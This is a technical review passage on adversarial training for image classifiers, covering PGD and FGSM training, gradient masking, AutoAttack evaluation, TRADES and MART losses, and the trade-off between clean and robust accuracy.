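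By 2022 the ensemble-trained networks had little protection left against transfer attacks. *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Global Momentum Initialization* (2022) reports an average success rate above 98.6% on seven networks. Four were the source models used to generate the attack and the other three were ensemble-trained, so the success rate on those three must have averaged at least 96.7%. The ensemble-trained networks remain standard targets for new transfer attacks, for example in *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks by an Input Transpose* (2025).

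### Training with PGD

Mądry and colleagues instead kept the attack on the network in training and made it stronger. They used PGD, which is the basic iterative method started from a random point within the budget. One training step goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of images and add random noise within the budget to each.
2. Compute the input gradient, take a small step along its sign and clip the result to the budget. Do this K times.
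3. Replace the original images with the results and keep their labels.
4. Compute the weight gradient at the altered images and update the weights.

On MNIST, Madry et al. (2017) used ε = 0.3 and 40 attack steps of size 0.01. On CIFAR-10, they used ε = 8 and seven attack steps of size 2, on the 0–255 scale. They did not restart the attack within a training step, because each image gets a new random start the next time it comes up.

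The min-max problem contains only the worst-case loss, which is already an upper bound on the clean loss, so training uses no separate clean loss. Mądry's group also described FGSM training as replacing every image with its attacked version, and did not mix in clean images.

The computation is easy to count in pairs of one forward and one backward pass:

| Training | Pairs for the attack | Pairs for the weights | Total per update |
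|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| FGSM | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| PGD, CIFAR-10 setting | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| PGD, MNIST setting | 40 | 1 | 41 |

PGD training takes four times as much computation per update as FGSM training on CIFAR-10, and about twenty times as much on MNIST. Adding a clean loss widens the gap slightly, because it adds almost no computation to FGSM training. PGD with a random start never processes the clean image, so a clean loss would require a ninth pair of forward and backward passes in the CIFAR-10 setting.

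The method depends on PGD finding points close to the maximum loss. Mądry's group checked this by restarting PGD 100,000 times on each of several images. The runs ended at many different points, with perturbations nearly at right angles to one another, but the final losses were almost the same. The group conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much higher losses, and that a network robust to PGD would therefore be robust to all such attacks.

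They also found that robustness requires larger networks. Small MNIST networks trained on PGD examples learned nothing and assigned every image to one class, although they could learn the clean images easily. This may partly explain why multi-step training had failed on ImageNet in 2016.

### What Danskin's theorem justifies

Step 4 lowers the loss at the particular images that PGD found. Training is supposed to lower the worst-case loss, and the worst image changes as the weights change. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, connects the two. Write the worst-case loss for one image as φ(θ) = max L(θ, x + δ, y), with δ ranging over the allowed perturbations. If L has a continuous gradient with respect to the weights and exactly one perturbation δ* attains the maximum, then

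$$\nabla \varphi(\theta) = \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x + \delta^*, y)$$

One can therefore find the image with the highest loss, hold it fixed and take the ordinary weight gradient. Huang's group proved nearly the same result for its own method in 2015.

The conditions do not hold exactly in practice. ReLU units give the loss kinks, though Mądry and colleagues argue that training will almost never land on one. A more serious problem is that PGD finds local maxima. They respond that a local maximum is the true maximum within some smaller set of perturbations, so the update still makes progress against an attacker restricted to that set. This argument does not cover perturbations outside the set, where the loss might rise.

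They also claim in a corollary that when several perturbations tie for the maximum, moving the weights against the gradient at any one of them lowers the worst-case loss. The theorem doesn't support this. For example, if the loss is δθ, with a single weight θ and δ between −1 and 1, the worst-case loss is |θ|. At θ = 0 every δ attains the maximum, and the gradient at δ = 1 is 1. Moving θ against that gradient makes θ negative, which raises |θ|. Exact ties may be rare, but PGD found many separate maxima with nearly equal losses, so an update that lowers the loss at one could raise it at another.

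The main support for the method is therefore experimental. The loss on PGD examples fell steadily throughout training on both datasets. The theorem supports using FGSM only if the single step lands near the maximum, and at the degenerate optimum the step lands far from the maximum.

### FGSM-trained networks under PGD

Mądry and colleagues trained the same wide CIFAR-10 network in three ways and tested its accuracy at ε = 8:

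| Training | Clean | FGSM | Random step, then FGSM | PGD-7 | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 95.2% | 32.7% | 25.1% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| FGSM examples only | 90.3% | 95.1% | 95.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD examples only | 87.3% | 56.1% | 60.3% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

After FGSM training, the network had almost perfect accuracy under FGSM but none under PGD, where ordinary training did slightly better. A smaller network scored 90.9% under FGSM and 0.0% under PGD. Both networks were more accurate on FGSM images than on clean ones, which Mądry's group attributed to label leaking.

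Adding a random step before FGSM (R+FGSM) had revealed gradient masking in the ImageNet networks, but it made no difference here. A network that passes the R+FGSM test may still have gradient masking.

In transferred attacks, PGD examples made on an ordinary wide network left the FGSM-trained one with 56.5% accuracy, so an attacker without a similar network would have found it moderately robust. Examples made on a second FGSM-trained copy with different starting weights reduced its accuracy to 0.0%.

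Mądry's group found that on MNIST at ε = 0.3, networks trained on FGSM examples were not robust to PGD, whatever their size. The PGD-trained network kept 89.3% accuracy under the strongest white-box attack in the study, which took 100 steps from each of 20 random starts. The group noted that FGSM can be adequate for training at smaller ε, where the loss is often close enough to linear that a single step gives nearly the same result as PGD.

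### Signs of masked gradients

By 2018 most new defences reported tests against iterative attacks, but those tests could also miss weaknesses. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from the ICLR 2018 conference that were presented as robust to white-box attacks, but without a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, their term for gradient masking built into the design of a defence. They distinguish this from the masking that Tramèr's group had found, which a network learns in training.

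"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" describes three forms of gradient masking and an attack for each. If a defence includes an operation with no useful derivative, the attacker runs it normally in the forward pass and substitutes a smooth approximation in the backward pass. If the defence is random, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. If it applies a network so many times that gradients vanish or explode, the attacker rewrites the problem in other variables. These attacks defeated six of the seven defences that masked gradients completely and the seventh partly. Two other defences did not mask gradients. They were PGD training, which kept 47% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031, and the cascade training of Na's group, which had claimed only limited robustness.

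The three also listed five results that suggest masked gradients:

- A single-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one.
- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box one.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation fails on some images.
- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples that a gradient-based attack missed.
- A larger budget does not raise the success rate.

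A properly working attack could not produce any of these five results. An unlimited attacker, for instance, should always succeed, because it can replace the image with one from another class. One of the seven defences, which encodes each pixel as a string of binary values, had shown the second sign in its own published tests. Its accuracy was 80% under a white-box attack and 67% on examples transferred from another network. The new attack reduced its accuracy to 30%, below what PGD training achieved without the encoding.

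The first sign would not have caught the FGSM-trained networks on CIFAR-10, because iterative attacks work well on them and only single-step attacks fail. The list is for checking whether an iterative attack is working properly, and it assumes that the evaluation includes one.

### AutoAttack

Running PGD still required choices, and a poor choice made a defence look better. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, identified two common causes of failure. The first is a fixed step size. The second is the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient with respect to the input is

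$$(p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \ne y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

When the network gives the correct class a probability very close to one, every term in the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is nearly zero, and the computer may round the whole gradient to zero. Multiplying all the logits by a large constant has this effect without changing any classification. One published CIFAR-10 network kept 79.67% accuracy under an attack on the cross-entropy loss, but 41.16% under the same kind of attack on a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the logits.

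Their replacement loss, the difference of logits ratio, is

$$-\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}$$

where the denominator is the gap between the largest and third-largest logits. Scaling the logits changes the top and bottom equally, so the ratio stays the same.

AutoAttack combines four attacks with fixed settings:

1. **APGD on cross-entropy.** This is PGD with momentum and an automatic step size. The step starts at 2ε and halves whenever progress stalls, and the search then resumes from the best point so far. It runs for 100 iterations.
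2. **Targeted APGD on the logit ratio.** The same search aims in turn at each of the nine most likely wrong classes, again for 100 iterations each.
3. **Targeted FAB.** This attack looks for the smallest perturbation that crosses the boundary to each of nine wrong classes.
4. **Square Attack.** This one makes random changes and keeps those that help, for up to 5,000 queries. It uses the network's scores and no gradients at all, so masking cannot mislead it in the same way.

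An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. The two APGD attacks alone can require 1,000 forward and backward passes per image, compared with one for FGSM.

Croce and Hein ran it on 49 published networks that use no randomness. Robust accuracy was lower than originally reported for all but one, which differed by 0.03 points. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight. Robust accuracy for the CIFAR-10 network from Mądry's group fell only from 47.04% to 44.04%, and several later defences reported as improvements on it turned out to be weaker. These results support the group's conjecture about PGD fairly well, at least for networks trained with PGD.

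The MNIST results are less reassuring, because Square Attack found the most adversarial examples on eight of the nine networks and tied on the ninth. On the PGD-trained network it left 88.56% accuracy, compared with 90.57% for either version of APGD. An attack that doesn't use gradients should not beat attacks that do, so there is probably some gradient masking. Mądry and colleagues inspected their network and found that its first layer used only three of its 32 filters, each of which set pixels below a threshold to zero. Such a filter removes small perturbations of dark pixels, and its gradient there is zero.

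Li, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *On Norm-Agnostic Robustness of Adversarial Training*, found much stronger masking under a different norm. A PGD-trained MNIST network had 92.8% accuracy under an ordinary L2 PGD attack with a budget of 4. When they averaged each gradient over random points around the image, accuracy fell to 0.0%. They concluded that multi-step training can also reach a degenerate optimum, although they did not see this on CIFAR-10. The L∞ robustness on MNIST is real but easy to get, because nearly all pixels are close to black or white. Tramèr and colleagues rounded the pixels of MNIST images before giving them to a network with no adversarial training, and its error under an iterative attack at ε = 0.3 was only 11.4%.

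Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and did not claim it was the strongest possible attack. AutoAttack became the basis of RobustBench, a public leaderboard with more than 120 defended networks by the time of *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). The leaderboard also lists the lowest accuracy to which any attack has reduced each network.

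### What an FGSM accuracy can show

FGSM tests only one point near each image, so high accuracy under it doesn't show that a network is robust to other perturbations within the budget. Low accuracy does prove that the network is vulnerable, because each misclassified image is an adversarial example within that budget. FGSM accuracy also doesn't rank networks reliably. The wide CIFAR-10 network trained on FGSM examples reaches 95.1% under FGSM, compared with 56.1% for the PGD-trained network, but under PGD-20 its accuracy is 0.0%, while the PGD-trained network's is 45.8%.

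Some accuracies reported against FGSM cannot be true measures of robustness. Mądry and colleagues point out that Shaham's group reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7. An attacker who can change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image uniformly grey, and a classifier must then give the same answer for every image.

Testing with FGSM can also underestimate an attacker on undefended networks, particularly when the attacker wants a specific wrong class. Carlini and Wagner ran FGSM with random target classes and no limit on perturbation size. It succeeded on 42% of MNIST images and 51% of CIFAR-10 images, while the iterative version succeeded on all of them.

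FGSM accuracy is more informative when reported with accuracy under a multi-step attack at the same perturbation budget. If the two are close, the loss is probably near enough to linear for a single step to work. If FGSM accuracy is much higher than multi-step accuracy, or higher than clean accuracy, the single step has stopped finding the images that fool the model. The gap between the two attacks can also open suddenly partway through single-step training, a failure later named catastrophic overfitting, and monitoring FGSM accuracy alone will not reveal it.

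## 2018–2026: The clean loss in multi-step adversarial training

Mądry's group trained on the PGD loss alone, and their network was 87.3% accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images, compared with 95.2% after ordinary training. From 2018, several groups added the clean loss back to recover some of the lost accuracy.

### Logit pairing on ImageNet

Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, brought PGD training to ImageNet. Their objective weighted the clean loss and the PGD loss equally. They found that this worked better than the pure min-max objective and helped preserve clean accuracy, but they published no figures for the pure version. Training Inception v3 took about six days on 53 GPUs, with 1,600 images per step.

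They then added a term that pulls the logits of the two images together. If z(x) is the list of logits for an image x, and x′ is its attacked version, the loss for one image is

$$L(\theta, x, y) + L(\theta, x', y) + \lambda\,\|z(x) - z(x')\|_2^2$$

A network can learn from the labels alone that a photograph of a cat and its attacked version both show cats, but not that the attacked version was made from that photograph. The pairing term adds this information.

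The table gives the lowest accuracy under any attack they tried, with perturbations of up to 16/255 and up to ten steps. All the attacks were targeted, because an untargeted attack on ImageNet may only change the prediction from one breed of dog to another.

| Training | White-box | Transferred attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.7% | not reported |
| Single-step, 2016 | 1.5% | not reported |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 1.3% | 47.1% |
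| Clean loss and PGD loss | 3.9% | 36.5% |
| The same with logit pairing | 27.9% | 46.7% |

In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) showed that the improvement from 3.9% to 27.9% did not hold under a stronger attack. In the same targeted setting, they reduced the accuracy of a network trained with logit pairing to 0.6%. They also plotted the loss around individual images and found that logit pairing could make it lower and bumpier close to the image. A ten-step attack can stall on such a surface, so the improvement in the original test was mostly due to a weak attack.

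Kannan's group also proposed two fast methods that use no adversarial examples. Clean logit pairing makes the logits of two randomly chosen clean images similar, and logit squeezing penalises large logits. With added noise during training, logit squeezing reached 86.4% accuracy under PGD on MNIST at ε = 0.3. Neither method trains the network to give the same answer to an image and its neighbours, so this robustness should have looked suspicious. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues concluded in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018) that both methods only make adversarial examples harder for gradient-based attacks to find. They thought adversarial logit pairing, the full method, might give some real robustness, but much less than Kannan's group had claimed.

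### TRADES

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, also compared the clean and attacked outputs, but derived the comparison from a bound on the robust error. Their theory covers two classes, labelled y = ±1, and a classifier that computes a score f(x) and predicts its sign. An attacker can succeed on an image in two ways. Either the classifier already gets the clean image wrong, or it gets the clean image right but the decision boundary lies within the budget. The error under attack is therefore a sum:

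$$R_{\text{rob}} = R_{\text{nat}} + R_{\text{bdy}}$$

R_nat is the error on clean images and R_bdy, the boundary error, is the share of images that are correct but too close to the boundary. Training cannot minimise either directly, because a count of errors has no useful gradient. Zhang's group replaced each with a surrogate loss φ, such as the hinge or logistic loss, and proved that

$$R_{\text{rob}} - R^*_{\text{nat}} \;\le\; \psi^{-1}\big(R_\phi - R^*_\phi\big) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\| \le \varepsilon} \phi\big(f(x)\,f(x')/\lambda\big)\Big]$$

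R_φ is the average surrogate loss on clean images, and a star marks the lowest value any classifier could reach. The function ψ⁻¹ converts excess surrogate loss into an upper bound on excess error. For the hinge loss, ψ⁻¹ is the identity function, so the bound equals the excess surrogate loss.

The last term is new and does not contain the label y. If an allowed perturbation of x can reach the boundary, some allowed x′ has a score of zero or of the opposite sign to f(x), so f(x)f(x′) is not positive. The surrogate loss is at least 1 at that x′, so the average of its maximum over x′ is at least the share of images this close to the boundary.

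For networks with many classes, Zhang and colleagues dropped ψ⁻¹ and used a loss between the two predictions. They called the method TRADES. In the form that most later papers use, the objective is

$$L(\theta, x, y) + \beta \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid x')\big)$$

where β corresponds to 1/λ. One training step goes as follows:

1. Add a very small amount of Gaussian noise to the clean image, where the gradient of the divergence would be zero.
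2. Take K small steps along the sign of the gradient of the divergence, clipping the result to the budget.
3. Compute the clean loss and β times the divergence, and update the weights on their sum.

The TRADES loss has the same form as the 2015 virtual adversarial training loss, but it uses an L∞ budget, a multi-step attack and a much larger weight on the regularization term. Miyato's group wanted to improve accuracy with unlabelled images and set this weight to λ = 1, while Zhang's group wanted robustness and usually set it to β = 6.

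The theory supports the general form of the loss better than its details. The bound assumes the exact maximum, which PGD only approximates, and the extension to more than two classes is a heuristic. Zhang's group proved that the bound is tight for some distribution and classifier, which need not resemble real data. They also measured it on MNIST's 1s and 3s and found that it exceeded the quantity it bounds by about 0.006, a gap they called very small. But that quantity was also only about 0.006, because the classifiers were more than 99.3% robust, so the bound was about twice the true value.

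### TRADES and the mixed loss in numbers

The mixed loss of 2014 compares both predictions with the label. TRADES compares the clean prediction with the label and the attacked prediction with the clean one. Suppose that there are two classes and a network gives the true class a probability of 0.9 on the clean image and 0.4 on the attacked one. The clean loss is −ln 0.9 = 0.105 and the adversarial loss is −ln 0.4 = 0.916, so the mixed loss at α = 0.5 is

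$$0.5 \times 0.105 + 0.5 \times 0.916 = 0.51$$

The divergence between the two predictions is

$$0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.4} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.6} = 0.551$$

and TRADES at β = 6 gives 0.105 + 6 × 0.551 = 3.41. The sizes of the two losses aren't comparable, because their weights add up to different totals. It is more useful to see how each one responds when the predictions change:

| Clean probability | Attacked probability | Mixed loss, α = 0.5 | TRADES, β = 6 |
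|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.51 | 3.41 |
| 0.99 | 0.4 | 0.46 | 5.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.61 | 1.61 |

If the network becomes more confident on the clean image while the attacked prediction stays the same, the mixed loss falls and the TRADES loss rises. The TRADES loss is lower for a clean prediction of 0.5 than for one of 0.9 that an attacker can overturn. In the last row, the network is wrong and the attack doesn't change its prediction, so the divergence is zero and only the clean loss moves the network towards the right answer.

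The loss also depends on the direction of the divergence. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) puts the attacked prediction first, which raises the divergence in this example to 0.751 and the total loss to 4.61.

Zhang's group compared several losses on the wide CIFAR-10 network from Mądry's experiments, at ε = 0.031:

| Training loss | Clean | PGD-20 |
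|---|---|---|
| PGD loss only | 87.30% | 47.04% |
| Mixed loss | 85.25% | 45.89% |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 88.64% | 49.14% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.92% | 56.61% |

TRADES with β = 1 had higher clean and robust accuracy than PGD training. With β = 6, its clean accuracy was 2.4 points lower than that of PGD training, but its robust accuracy was 9.6 points higher. The mixed loss did worse than the PGD loss even on clean images. Including a clean term should improve clean accuracy, so the mixed-loss network may not have been well tuned.

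On a smaller network, ResNet-18, raising β from 0.1 to 1 reduced clean accuracy from 91.3% to 87.0% and raised robust accuracy from 26.5% to 44.7%. The trade-off was worse at higher values: raising β from 3 to 5 reduced clean accuracy by 2.1 points and raised robust accuracy by only 1.0 point.

### MART and later comparisons

The proof behind TRADES has a loose step. Boundary error counts only images that the network classifies correctly, but the final bound drops this condition, so TRADES also keeps the predictions stable on clean images that the network gets wrong. Wang, Zou and colleagues addressed this in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples* (2020), which introduced misclassification-aware adversarial training, or MART. They had found that the treatment of misclassified images during training has a large effect on the final robustness. Their loss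 is

$$-\ln p_y(x') - \ln\Big(1 - \max_{k \ne y} p_k(x')\Big) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid x')\big)\,\big(1 - p_y(x)\big)$$

The first two terms form an adversarial loss that also penalises the strongest wrong class. The last factor gives the divergence the most weight when the network assigns a low probability to the clean image's true class. In the worked example this factor is 0.1, so with λ = 6 the divergence contributes 0.33, compared with 3.30 in TRADES. MART has no separate clean loss, and the clean image affects training only through the weighted divergence.

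In *MemLoss*, Mahdi, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2025) add a similar weighted divergence to the TRADES loss, computed on adversarial images saved from earlier passes through the data. In a two-dimensional toy problem, they had seen the decision boundary shift in response to the latest attacks and expose points it had protected one pass earlier.

Stronger tests and equal training conditions have reduced the advantage of TRADES and MART. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, trained all three methods on CIFAR-10 with the same schedule, a ten-step attack and ε = 8/255, and averaged three runs:

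| Training | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, AutoAttack | WideResNet-28-10, clean | WideResNet-28-10, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 82.92% | 46.74% | 87.49% | 50.96% |
| TRADES | 79.67% | 47.62% | 85.35% | 51.88% |
| MART | 77.93% | 46.70% | 82.78% | 50.89% |

TRADES was about 0.9 points more robust than PGD training but two to three points less accurate on clean examples. MART had the highest accuracy of the three under PGD-10, at 53.61% on ResNet-18, but the entire gain disappeared under AutoAttack.

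Changing the training budget can also move PGD training along the same trade-off, without a new loss. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, cite a 2020 study by Gowal, Qin and colleagues which found that this gives results comparable to TRADES and MART. The first-order formula for the mixed loss predicts a similar effect. It depends on the clean weight α and the budget ε only through the product (1 − α)ε, so raising α is equivalent to lowering ε. In Hou and Liu's experiments, PGD training at 8/255 had 84.07% clean accuracy and 43.10% accuracy under PGD-20, compared with 81.92% and 41.50% for TRADES with β = 2.

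### Must accuracy and robustness conflict?

Every loss so far trades some clean accuracy for robustness. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) that no method can avoid this trade-off on some data. They constructed a two-class problem in which one feature equals the label, +1 or −1, with probability p, say 95%. Many other features are noisy, each with a small mean of +η or −η that matches the label's sign. A classifier that adds up enough of these weak features is almost always right. But an attacker who can change each feature by up to 2η can give all the weak features the same distribution they have in the other class.

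They proved that any classifier with a clean error of at most δ has a robust accuracy of at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With p = 0.95 and a clean error of 1%, robust accuracy can't exceed 19%. A classifier that ignores the weak features is 95% accurate with or without the attack. The weak features are a simplified model of the useful non-robust features that Ilyas's group later found in CIFAR-10.

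Zhang's group gave a simpler example. The inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the label alternates between the two classes on intervals of width ε. The best classifier for clean inputs makes no errors on them, but its robust error is 100% because an attacker can always move an input into a neighbouring interval. A classifier that always gives the same answer has a clean error and a robust error of 50%.

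This second example breaks the usual assumption that a change within the budget doesn't change the true class. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues checked that assumption on common image datasets in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020). According to Wang and colleagues' summary, images of different classes were usually more than 2ε apart, so the regions an attacker can reach from two classes don't overlap. A classifier that is both accurate and robust on those images must therefore exist. On this view, the trade-off is a fault of current training methods.

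The existence of such a classifier doesn't mean that training can find it from the available images. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues studied this problem in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018), with two classes that form round Gaussian clouds in d dimensions. At a suitable noise level, a single labelled example is enough to learn a classifier with at most 1% clean error. But if the number of examples is below

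$$c\,\frac{\varepsilon^2 \sqrt{d}}{\log d}$$

for some constant c, every learning method has an expected robust error close to 50%, which is no better than guessing. The extra data need not have labels. Alayrac, Uesato and colleagues proved in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) that one labelled example and a number of unlabelled ones proportional to ε²√d reduce the robust error to 1% in the same problem.

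*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* links the loss of clean accuracy to a shortage of data. In linear regression without noise, training on perturbed examples can raise the clean error even when the best linear predictor is perfect on both clean and perturbed inputs. The paper proposes robust self-training, which first trains an ordinary model and uses it to label extra images. When the robust model trains on those images with TRADES, the ordinary model's predictions replace both the label and the clean prediction. The robust model therefore learns to match the ordinary model's accurate predictions on clean inputs and to keep those predictions under attack.

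These results are compatible. The example from Tsipras's group proves that clean and robust accuracy can conflict, but not that they do for photographs at ε = 8/255. The separation between classes suggests that they don't, at least for the images in the datasets studied. The sample-size argument explains how a trade-off can appear anyway, and it has the most empirical support, since extra data improve both accuracies. None of the three arguments predicts how large the trade-off should be for a given network.

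### Separate batch statistics and AdvProp

Mixing clean and adversarial images in training lowers robust accuracy partly because of batch normalisation. In 2019, Xie and Yuille removed the clean images from PGD training on ImageNet and found that robust accuracy rose by 18.3 points. The result was surprising because Kurakin's group had recommended mixed batches and Kannan's group had kept the clean loss on the same dataset.

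Xie and Yuille argued that clean and adversarial images act like data from two different sources. When a batch contains both, its mean and variance describe neither group well, and no fixed estimate of them suits the attacked images the network must classify at test time. They therefore gave the network separate batch normalisation layers for clean and adversarial images, with all other weights shared. Training on the mixture then made the network much more robust.

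At test time, someone has to choose between the two sets without knowing whether an image has been attacked. The adversarial set gives robustness, while the clean set gives higher clean accuracy but almost no robustness. The remedy therefore restores the robustness lost to clean images, but neither set provides both that robustness and the higher clean accuracy.

*Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training* later questioned this explanation, attributing more of the benefit to the learned scale and shift that follow each normalisation than to the statistics. Each set of layers has its own scale and shift, so the network can adjust its features to two tasks.

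*Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2019) used adversarial training to improve accuracy on clean images rather than robustness to attack. Its method, AdvProp, trains on the sum of a clean and an adversarial loss. It sends the adversarial images through their own normalisation layers and discards those layers after training. AdvProp raised the clean accuracy of EfficientNet-B7, a large ImageNet network, by 0.7 points, and its accuracy on images with blur, noise and similar damage by 6.5 points. Larger networks gained more.

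Like the 2014 experiments, AdvProp uses adversarial examples as a regulariser. In 2016, adversarial training slightly reduced clean accuracy on ImageNet, which Kurakin's group attributed to underfitting. AdvProp's results suggest that shared normalisation may have caused some of that loss, although the networks and attacks in the two studies also differ.

### The clean weight as an input

A fixed clean weight must be chosen before training, and changing it requires training a new network. *Once-for-All Adversarial Training* (2020), by Wang, Chen and colleagues, makes the weight an input to the network, along with the image. For each training example, the method draws a clean weight α at random, gives it to the network and uses it to compute the mixed loss. A small additional network turns α into a scale and shift for the features in each layer. The method also uses two sets of batch normalisation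 layers, one for when the loss has no adversarial term and one for when it does.

After training, the user can choose any α without changing the weights. The group reported results similar to or better than those of networks trained separately for each α. The user must still guess about the threat, because the network in its clean setting is only as robust as an ordinary classifier.

Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, get an adjustable balance without any training. They run an accurate ordinary network and a robust one on the same image and average their probabilities:

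$$(1-w)\,p_{\text{std}}(x) + w\,p_{\text{rob}}(x), \qquad w \ge \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The robust network needs at least half the weight because an attack can make the ordinary network assign nearly all its probability to a wrong class. Averaging works because robust networks tend to be much more confident when they are right than when they are wrong. The ordinary network can therefore correct the robust network's low-confidence mistakes on clean images, while the robust network's high-confidence answers outweigh the ordinary network's errors under attack. Bai's group increased this difference in confidence by applying a three-parameter transformation to the robust network's logits. On CIFAR-100, the combined model was 7.86 points more accurate than the best single robust network on clean images and 0.87 points less accurate under attacks designed for the combined model.

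This is a better trade-off than any of the training losses above provides, but it requires two networks at test time, and the robust one must still be adversarially trained.

### Conflicting gradients

A weighted sum of two losses can fail to lower both of them. Let g_c be the weight gradient of the clean loss and g_a that of the adversarial loss. A small step of size η against their weighted sum changes the clean loss by approximately

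$$-\eta\big(\alpha\,\|g_c\|^2 + (1-\alpha)\,g_c \cdot g_a\big)$$

If the gradients point in broadly opposite directions, the dot product is negative and can outweigh the first term. For example, if g_c = (1, 0) and g_a = (−2, 1), then at α = 0.5 the clean loss rises by 0.5η and the adversarial loss falls by 1.5η, even though the two losses have equal weight. Only a clean weight between 0.67 and 0.71 lowers both losses. This range changes with every batch, so a fixed weight will often be outside it.

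In *Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training* (2024), Xue, Wang and colleagues showed in theory and in experiments that the conflict between the clean and adversarial losses grows with the attack budget. This helps explain why clean weights that work for small perturbations do not carry over to large ones. They replaced the fixed weight with one that depends on the conflict at each step.

TRADES has its own conflict, between the clean loss and the divergence term. In the example with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the clean loss falls at a rate of 1.1 as the clean probability rises, while the divergence term rises at a rate of 15.6. The network can therefore reduce its total loss quickly by becoming less sure of a correct answer. *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2024) identifies this kind of conflict between consistency and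 classification. Its method treats the clean output as fixed when computing the gradient of the consistency term, so that only the attacked output moves towards the clean one. It also uses separate batch normalisation for clean and attacked images.

### Recent results on choosing the weight

Hou and Liu give the network the perturbation budget as an input, where *Once-for-All Adversarial Training* gives it the loss weight. Each training image gets a budget of 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 out of 255, and the distribution favours 0, the clean case. On average this is a mixed loss whose clean weight is the probability of drawing 0, with the adversarial part divided equally among four budgets. They varied that probability on CIFAR-10 and tested each network with the correct budget as its input:

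| Clean share | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, PGD-20 at 8/255 | WideResNet-28-10, clean | WideResNet-28-10, PGD-20 at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 92.08% | 43.45% | 94.19% | 48.27% |
| 33% | 92.77% | 44.85% | 94.56% | 46.63% |
| 43% | 93.85% | 45.16% | 94.35% | 45.36% |
| 50% | 93.62% | 44.23% | 94.91% | 43.71% |

Hou and Liu recommend a moderate bias towards clean images. That fits their results for the smaller network, where clean and robust accuracy both improved as the clean share rose to 43%. In the wider network, each increase in the clean share reduced robustness. Robust accuracy fell by 4.6 points in total, while clean accuracy rose by 0.7 points. On CIFAR-100, raising the clean share from 20% to 50% increased ResNet-18's clean accuracy from 64.49% to 68.68% and left its robust accuracy at about 18%. The best clean share therefore depends on the network and the data.

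The PGD-20 results probably overstate the robustness of networks that take the perturbation budget as an input. ResNet-18 with this input was two points more accurate under PGD-20 than with ordinary PGD training, but under AutoAttack at 8/255 its accuracy was 25.28%, compared with 31.29% for ordinary PGD training. In the wider network the deficit was 13 points. The method probably made the gradients less useful to the attacker. Robustness also depends on the input matching the attack. When the input indicated clean images but the attack used 8/255, accuracy under PGD-20 was 11.68%.

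Ye, Wang and Bhandare (2025), in *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection*, use the clean loss to save computation. They compute it on every image in a batch but run PGD on only a quarter of them, and add the two average losses with a weight on the clean one. The selection favours images with a small margin, the difference between the correct logit and the largest wrong one. These are the results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

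| Training | Clean | PGD-40 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 89.27% | 11.55% |
| PGD on all images | 78.73% | 38.02% |
| PGD on a random quarter | 71.28% | 30.23% |
| PGD on a quarter, by margin | 79.32% | 40.25% |

Selection by margin beat full PGD training on both measures, and random selection did much worse. But the undefended network kept 11.55% accuracy under PGD at 8/255, when it should have kept almost none, so the attack was probably weak. The full PGD baseline is also poor. Wang and colleagues trained the same architecture with PGD and reached 82.92% clean accuracy and 51.81% under PGD-10. Running ten attack steps on only a quarter of the images should reduce computation by nearly two-thirds, but training time fell by only 22%, from 256 to 199 minutes.

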